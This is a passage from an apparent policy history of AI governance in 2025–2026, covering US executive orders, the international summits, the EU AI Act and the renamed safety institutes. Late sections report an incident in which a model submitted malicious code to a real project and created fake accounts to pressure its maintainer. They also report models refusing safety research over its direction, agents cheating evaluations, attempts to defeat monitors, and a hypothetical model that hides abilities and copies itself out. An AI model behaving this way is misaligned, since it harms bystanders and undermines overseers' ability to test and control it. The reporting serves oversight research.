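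"Licensing" is also too generous a word for what happened, because an applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria and can appeal a refusal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that developers can now have flagship products suspended in private, with little notice and under criteria the public has never seen. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this pattern of separate interventions in particular companies a "shadow AI policy".

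The administration finished the framework by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). More than two months later, the White House had still not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article of 13 October, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's institute, which depends on developers for access to models.

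### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's proposals

On 28 July 2026, while the framework was still secret, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for stronger measures in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. These tools would make it possible to slow development, but the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

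Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued for faster political action in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello, and noted that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the leading developers. In September he called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

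Washington did not take up the AI executives' call for regulation. In mid-September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. When the White House announced an accord with the industry two weeks later, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The executives' warnings may have hurt their cause. By late October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders and treating them as a political liability.

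Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out what a law might contain in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Developers of frontier models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that evaluators had time to find problems before they carried over to the next model.

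These proposals go further than SB 1047, which let developers write their own safety protocols and gave no official the power to approve or forbid training in advance. In 2024 Anthropic wanted to cut back California's power to act before any harm occurred, but two years later its chief executive asked for federal officials to have a stronger version of that power.

Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. In early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all appealed on the same day for strict limits. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) responded with much the same suspicion as Sacks, that the companies might want rules to protect their position from new competitors.

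Part of the objection is reasonable. A company with billions in revenue could pay for resident evaluators and withstand a 90-day wait far more easily than a challenger could, and slowing every frontier developer would help preserve the current ranking. But the most expensive duties would fall on whoever had the strongest models, and a law could exempt smaller developers, as SB 1047 did. Lee records that Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" in October 2025, more than a year before Amodei published these terms, so the accusation is weak evidence about this plan. Whether it is fair depends on details that Congress would have to write, especially which companies the law would cover and who would appoint the evaluators.

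### How far the federal government reversed course

Official language changed first and most. Biden's order had "safe" in its title, while Trump's replacement used the language of dominance. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order changing the government's term to "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The government now uses the word for any AI product, but in the safety literature it means a system that surpasses humans in nearly every field, which is what many researchers fear most. On 4 December, Trump said the technology "might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

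The administration intervened in AI more than its language suggested. Order 14409 opens by condemning "overly burdensome regulation", but within a month of signing it the government had restricted two of the most capable models in the world. Biden's officials often talked about safety but never used Order 14110 to stop a model's release.

The federal institutions mostly survived, but authority moved from the technical agency that had housed the safety institute towards the security services and the White House. The NSA now decides which models count as dangerous. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). CAISI, which has since changed its name again, still tests models, though PBS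 News reported in November that CAISI's staff were informally answering to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). Intelligence agencies are well placed to judge cyber risks and can work with secret information, but they are less likely than a standards body to publish their findings.

Trump removed the federal duty to report large training runs, and as of December 2026 none of his later orders had restored it or required developers to test models before release. The administration had shown it was willing to intervene against a dangerous model, which few in the safety field would have predicted in January 2025. But developers could not know in advance what would trigger an intervention, and the public had no way to find out what had been tested.

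The Atlantic Council argues that only legislation would bind both this administration and the next, since a president can undo executive measures as easily as make them. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that a federal consensus on regulation was "almost unimaginable this year". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, but any AI bill they pass will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

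## The Paris summit and international AI policy

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, Vice President JD Vance explained the new American policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris. France and India co-chaired the meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Fifty-eight countries signed the final declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain had signed at Bletchley and Seoul but did not sign in Paris.

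### What the signatories left out

The texts from Seoul were the most specific of the three sets. In the ministerial statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), governments named two abilities that could make a frontier model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

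The Paris declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, contains no such proposals:

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe risks | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | None named |
| Thresholds | None | Governments plan to propose some before Paris | None |
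| Testing | Developers have a strong responsibility to test | Governments will promote outside evaluations and share test data | Not mentioned |
| Companies' commitments | Governments encourage openness about safety plans | Leaders "note" the new Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Signatories "note" the earlier commitments |

The last row shows the least change, since even at Seoul the leaders had only noted the companies' promises. But those companies were due to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and the declaration contains nothing about whether they had. The signatories praised the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only specific harm they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation.

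In Paris, governments gave up a plan they had made nine months earlier to agree on how much risk was too much. This removed no legal obligations from developers, because none of the three texts was legally binding.

### Vance's speech

Vance opened by telling the delegates that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of the Bletchley meeting. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers.

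Much of Vance's argument against regulation was about Europe. He complained that small firms faced endless compliance costs under the EU's data protection law and that some blocked European users. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also suggested that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competition, and said that when they do, politicians should ask whether a rule benefits the public or the incumbent.

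That is a sensible question to ask about any regulation, but it fit the most recent big dispute, over SB 1047, poorly. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed that bill the year before.

Vance was more receptive to security concerns. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse", and to work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He also warned other countries against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states. He compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, a weapon "dangerous in the wrong hands" but a tool of liberty in the right ones. On this view, the danger depends on who holds the technology. Vance did not discuss the risk that a developer might lose control of its own model, which governments had accepted as serious at both earlier summits.

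Reporters mostly quoted Vance's remark that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Fewer noticed his later qualification that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The speech's passages on security were a better guide to later policy than either line. The administration's action plan that July kept the work on weapons and dropped the work on social harms, and in 2026 officials restricted American models because they feared who might use them.

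French President Emmanuel Macron defended regulation at the summit. "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress," he said, arguing that AI would succeed only if people had confidence in it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "three-way rift" over the technology's future, though China and the European Union both signed the summit's statement and the United States did not.

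### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech, so the American objection has to be inferred. Deseret News (2025) connected his refusal to sign with his attack on content moderation. The text partly supports this, since its signatories promised to address risks to information integrity and Vance had just criticised European rules on "so-called misinformation". The signatories also endorsed gender equality, sustainable development and a dialogue on AI governance under the United Nations, none of which the Trump administration liked.

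The best evidence for this reading came a year later, when the United States endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not mention information integrity, gender or the United Nations, but it does include respect for national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States was apparently willing to sign a global statement on AI once the parts it disliked were gone.

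Britain's stated objection was that the Paris declaration was too weak, whereas the American complaint seems to have been that it called for too much of the wrong thing. A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. The government added that it agreed with much of the text, and it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

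Some safety advocates also thought the declaration was not worth signing, for reasons close to the British ones. Governments had recognised in 2023 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and now they had met without mentioning it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. The two refusals to sign are weak evidence of hostility to AI safety, because the declaration contained so little about safety.

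Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris declaration looks less convincing after the New Delhi summit. The New Delhi declaration is even vaguer about governance, and on security it contains little beyond a statement that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. Britain endorsed it, though a government that refused the Paris text for being too thin should have refused this one too. The simpler explanation is that Britain did not want to sign without the United States in 2025 and did not face that problem in 2026, although ministers may also have decided that a second refusal, at India's summit, would achieve nothing.

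### The organisers' case for a wider agenda

The French and Indian organisers broadened the agenda because they thought the first two summits had covered too few harms and involved too few countries. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who led the summit's working group on governance, explain that the group met for seven months and deliberately took a "broad lens", from technical standards to safety frameworks and ethics guidelines. Its members came from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups.

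António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, told the summit that a few companies and countries held the power of AI while most developing nations were "left out in the cold", and that the result could be a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". A conference on testing frontier models has limited appeal for a government with little computing power and no AI company of its own.

The wider agenda did produce things that Bletchley had not. Founding members launched a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest. The summit discussed AI's energy use, a first for the series according to its declaration. Signatories backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and said market concentration should be avoided. These are real problems, and some were easier to observe in early 2025 than a model escaping human control.

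The Paris statement also brought in more countries. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris, along with 36 other countries. The six that did not sign were the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. China, which had not signed at Seoul, signed in Paris.

But the organisers' argument explains only why they added subjects, not why they removed one. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had all accepted the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so a single paragraph repeating it would probably not have driven them away. Thresholds are a harder case, because the Seoul ministers who planned them represented 27 countries, not including China, and 58 governments might well have failed to agree on any. The organisers could still have asked the smaller group to finish that work separately.

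### New Delhi and the summits that followed

For a year after Paris, other international meetings followed much the same course. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Canada in June 2025 and issued a statement called *AI for Prosperity*. The statement, which Trump joined, was mainly about helping governments and small businesses adopt AI and supplying the energy for it.

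The New Delhi summit of February 2026 moved further from Bletchley than Paris had. Its declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk" or mention the earlier summits, and nearly every initiative it lists is explicitly voluntary. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, and Fortune (2026) described a week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration drew the most endorsements of the series, with 88 from countries and organisations at release and 91 by the later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Its lack of obligations made it easier for the United States, China, Russia and Iran all to endorse it.

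Days before the next G7 summit, at Évian in France in June 2026, Anthropic closed access to Claude Fable 5 and a second new model, Mythos 5, because the US government had demanded on security grounds that no foreigners use them. At the summit, the leaders promised closer cooperation on both the risks and the opportunities of advanced AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. They also discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use the most advanced American models.

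The allies, who in 2023 had worried about what frontier models might do, now also had to worry about whether Washington would let them have any. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest that citizens and businesses could safely use the best models. The American government had created the need for a trusted-partner scheme, and the scheme would also depend on it, because the G7 has no formal powers.

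Safety then returned to the titles of international statements. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI at an online meeting, and their chair issued a statement that raised the possibility of a high-level expert group, according to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. On 9 November the French presidency and Canada both published a joint declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The declaration opens with a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. The change of title is striking because Macron's government had hosted the summit that dropped the subject, though titles are easy for governments to change.

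The wider agenda has also survived. In Paris, governments reaffirmed a plan for a global dialogue on AI governance under the United Nations, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, and that the next AI summit will also be in Geneva, on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland wants to stress the participation of developing countries and make AI governance work in practice. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, which are closer to the concerns of the Paris summit than to those of Bletchley.

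Paris was part of a trend that lasted only about a year and a half. The trend most likely weakened because models became visibly more dangerous in the spring of 2026, when Mythos showed what AI could do to computer systems. Governments have not yet agreed on common thresholds, work that the Seoul summit left unfinished.

### The European Union kept its rules for frontier models

The European Union went ahead with regulating frontier AI even as its leaders talked more and more about competitiveness, so the retreat was not general. In Paris, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, and the same week the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The EU's legal duties for frontier developers still took effect six months later, on schedule.

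Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and SB 1047.

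The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that follows the code writes a safety framework much like those promised at Seoul. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

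Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No American federal law gives officials comparable powers over frontier models.

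The retreat came in another part of the Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the law. The final version is Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. Its main effect is to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers:

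| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives August 2026 as the old date for both groups, but the original Act already allowed products an extra year.

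According to the law firm Cooley, the official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. That was true, and it is unfair to enforce a rule before anyone can say how to meet it. The reason was also convenient for a Commission under pressure from industry and Washington to lighten its rules. Still, legislators used the package to tighten parts of the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it bans additional kinds of AI and gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a larger role. The Act's risk-based approach remains in place, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

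When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he recommended regulating AI by how risky its uses are instead of by the size of models. The EU did roughly the reverse by postponing its rules on risky uses and keeping the ones that depend on training computation. People worried about biased hiring software lost more from the Omnibus than the safety field did. Frontier developers' obligations increased in Europe in the same year that Trump removed the federal ones in the United States, although California and New York soon passed their own frontier laws. Most of these developers are American, so the European rules will matter only if the Commission enforces them against companies that Vance promised to defend.

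### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific work that governments commissioned at Bletchley also continued. Yoshua Bengio's group published an interim report before the Seoul summit, where ministers said they looked forward to receiving the final version before the Paris summit. The final report came out on 29 January 2025. About 100 experts had reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI could do, its risks and how well the available safeguards worked. The report made no policy recommendations, and the Paris declaration does not mention it.

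Two shorter updates followed in the autumn of 2025, and a second full edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. By then the evidence was more worrying. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which made good test results weaker evidence that a model is safe.

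The report gives governments a common account of the evidence but cannot make them act on it. The New Delhi declaration did not mention the report either. Its survival depended largely on Britain. Its secretariat sits inside UK AISI, which Britain renamed three days after the Paris summit.

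## The renaming of the British and American safety institutes

Britain removed the word "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. The group that links the two with eight other institutes also dropped the word. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute (2026).

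Neither institute was a regulator, so renaming them did not change developers' legal duties. But a new remit could affect which risks a government studied and how openly its researchers could report their findings.

### Safety and security

AI safety concerns harm from any cause, including a system that acts against its makers' intentions, while AI security concerns harm from hostile actors or harm to the state. Engineers also use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems themselves from theft and tampering. Safety and security overlap a great deal, but three cases show how they differ.

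If a model helps a novice make a dangerous virus, that is a safety problem because the developer did not intend it, and also a security problem because the novice means harm. An institute named for either safety or security would test for it, probably in the same way.

If an employer's software marks down qualified women, that is a safety problem in the broad sense, but it involves no enemy and doesn't endanger the state, so a security institute would leave it to others. The safety field, which concentrates on severe harms, mostly left such problems to others too.

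A model that deceives its developer, for example by hiding an ability during testing and then copying itself to an outside server after release, is harder to classify. It falls outside a narrow definition of security because no hostile person is involved, but a wider definition would include it, since a deceptive system inside a ministry's network could do as much damage as a spy. The best way to tell whether renaming an institute changed its subject is therefore to check whether it kept studying such models.

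### What the two governments announced

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference, saying that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". The UK government said the institute would now concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The team's first tasks included finding ways to stop people making abuse images with AI. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, becoming a partner of a company whose models its institute tests.

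Loss of control was missing from those examples, but Kyle (2025) restored it ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He cited Yoshua Bengio's international report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", not only from people misusing them. He also told the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

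This did not satisfy people who cared about social harms. One critic, in a statement published by UKAuthority, was "deeply concerned" that Kyle had cut bias from the institute's scope, and feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed. AI Now, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it took as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess what advanced models can do in sensitive areas of science. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge is different from putting it in a weapon, though working with military partners may make an institute more reluctant to publish.

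The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was more hostile to the earlier approach. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had only ever issued voluntary guidance. The renamed institute, CAISI, would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

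Other tasks on Lutnick's list had little to do with safety. CAISI would compare American and foreign AI, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The last task is a trade negotiator's job, and it gives CAISI a conflict of interest because any serious danger it found in an American model would be an argument for the foreign rules it is supposed to resist.

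The three cases come out differently under the two remits:

| Case | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model helps a novice make a pathogen | Included | Included |
| Model deceives its developer | Included, by Kyle's letter | Covert behaviour named only for adversaries' systems |
| Biased hiring tool | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The words "such as" left CAISI free to study deception in American models. But in mid-2025 most evidence of deceptive models came from experiments that researchers had designed to provoke deception, and an official concerned only with "demonstrable" risks could easily dismiss that evidence.

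In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group wanted the institute to survive, so it had good reason to welcome whatever was left, but MacKenzie's description turned out to be largely right about the testing programme.

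### CAISI: more tests and less independence

The American institute's troubles began months before Lutnick renamed it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, and the US delegation to the Paris summit included none of its staff. Later that month, Axios and other outlets reported that its parent agency, NIST, was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, recent hires with weak job protection. The institute was little more than a year old, so it might have lost much of its staff. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people, but the threat gave researchers a strong reason to look for work elsewhere. In March, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety and included a request to reduce "ideological bias" in models.

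Testing continued through these changes. Under Biden, the American institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had tested unreleased models with its British counterpart. In October 2025 both companies described further work with the two institutes to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, as Whittaker explains in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, shortly before Trump's order on voluntary review. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the arrangement as a way to combine the company's experience with national security expertise that only governments have.

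Under these agreements, developers can give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to. Its refusals show that the safeguard works at the time of the test, but not what a thief or a clever user could get from the model by removing it. NIST said in 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*.

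The public has seen few of those evaluations. In NIST's list of the centre's publications, every assessment of a named model since the June 2025 renaming is of a Chinese one. They cover several models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with the British institute. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The model's general abilities were close to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were close to those of an Anthropic model from four months earlier.

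Estimates like these help officials judge how long only a few American companies will have a dangerous ability. They are also easy for the administration to publish, since they usually show that the United States is ahead. Before the renaming, the institute had published joint results on unreleased American models. Americans now have to rely on the British institute for government findings on the strongest American models.

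CAISI has done some work on models that act against their makers' intentions. It has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a mild version of the problem, and guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing. The guidance strongly suggests that someone at CAISI thinks a model can cause trouble before its release.

In the autumn of 2026 the administration renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This renaming, at least, changed only the name, since the mission on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word Lutnick's list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

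By then the centre had more serious problems. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, the same as the institute's first budget under Biden and about an eighth of the British institute's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely some systems performed.

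The Associated Press overstates it when it says the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and later guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. But the criticism is fair for American models, which matter most.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff now answer informally to a White House office. Some people think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and it would be hard to tell because so little has been published.

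Lutnick's renaming was partly a change of subject for CAISI, which moved towards competition with China and away from loss of control. Its loss of independence, which came mostly in 2026, is more serious, because a centre with a narrow remit can still publish unwelcome results within it, but one that has no permanent director and whose staff answer informally to the White House is much less likely to do so.

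### UK AISI: the old subject with more money

The British institute grew after its renaming. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) promised an additional £120 million. The institute has moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister. Its director is now Henry de Zoete, who arranged for the government to hear the developers' warnings in 2023.

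The AI Security Institute has lost some senior people. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who had helped to build the institute's research programme, gave up the full-time job in September 2026 for personal reasons. Leung became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung's change of role is a loss to the institute, but not a sign of the turmoil that CAISI has been through.

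Research on loss of control expanded under the new name. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside alignment researchers. It began with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the total was £27 million. A government that wanted to drop the subject would probably not have started paying mathematicians and computer scientists around the world to study it. Some of the money came from frontier developers whose models the institute tests. This is awkward for the institute, but grants to outside researchers give the developers less influence than paying for the tests would.

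Researchers at the AI Security Institute also looked for signs that models would work against the people studying them. They evaluated four models and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, Nexairi Mentis reported in April 2026. However, two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with the research, sometimes because they objected to its direction. A refusal is much less worrying than sabotage because the researcher can see it, but it would still be a nuisance if safety researchers came to rely on AI for most of their work. By July 2026, the institute had published posts on cheating by frontier models in evaluations and on attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems.

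The institute's cyber work is closer to what its new name suggests. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that no earlier model had completed. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to do so, in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the models means very little. The simulated network also had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

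Ministers acted quickly on the Mythos result. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that AI minister Kanishka Narayan called the model the "most capable" the institute had ever evaluated for cyber. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI was becoming able to do work that once needed a few highly skilled criminals. The institute's founders had hoped that the government would be able to check a company's claim for itself and warn people within days, as it did here.

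Some of the institute's tests have made models safer before release. The think tank CEPA reports that the institute's researchers found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before the launch. The released model may still have had others, since CEPA adds that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

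The clearest example of a problem of both safety and security came from one of the institute's own mistakes. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left the internet connection on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute said no harm resulted, and in October it published a study of what had gone wrong, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

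For the study, researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful, so ignorance does not explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being in a test more often, which makes their restraint weaker evidence of how they would behave outside one. No hostile person had ordered the attack on the project, so an institute that studied only hostile people would have had no way to explain it.

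On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, published a letter in which the institute warned him about AI systems that build their own successors. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Bletchley's delegates had expressed a similar concern, and the letter's wording is if anything blunter. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish proposals for international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

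The renaming therefore changed little at the British institute. Ministers dropped bias from its remit and added crime, but it kept its main subject and got more money to study it. Its independence from ministers was limited from the start, because it has always been part of a government department. Its accountability to Parliament could also be better. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

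The institute depends even more on American companies, which has become a bigger problem than its name. According to the Financial Times, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, though it gave access to comparable American organisations. The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

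The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. One missing model does not prove that access is ending, but the American government had already cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models once that summer, and a company has little to gain by annoying that government to please the British one. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

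Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI, which did not see the model, has more capacity overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Britain's Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election.

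## Britain's delayed law on frontier AI

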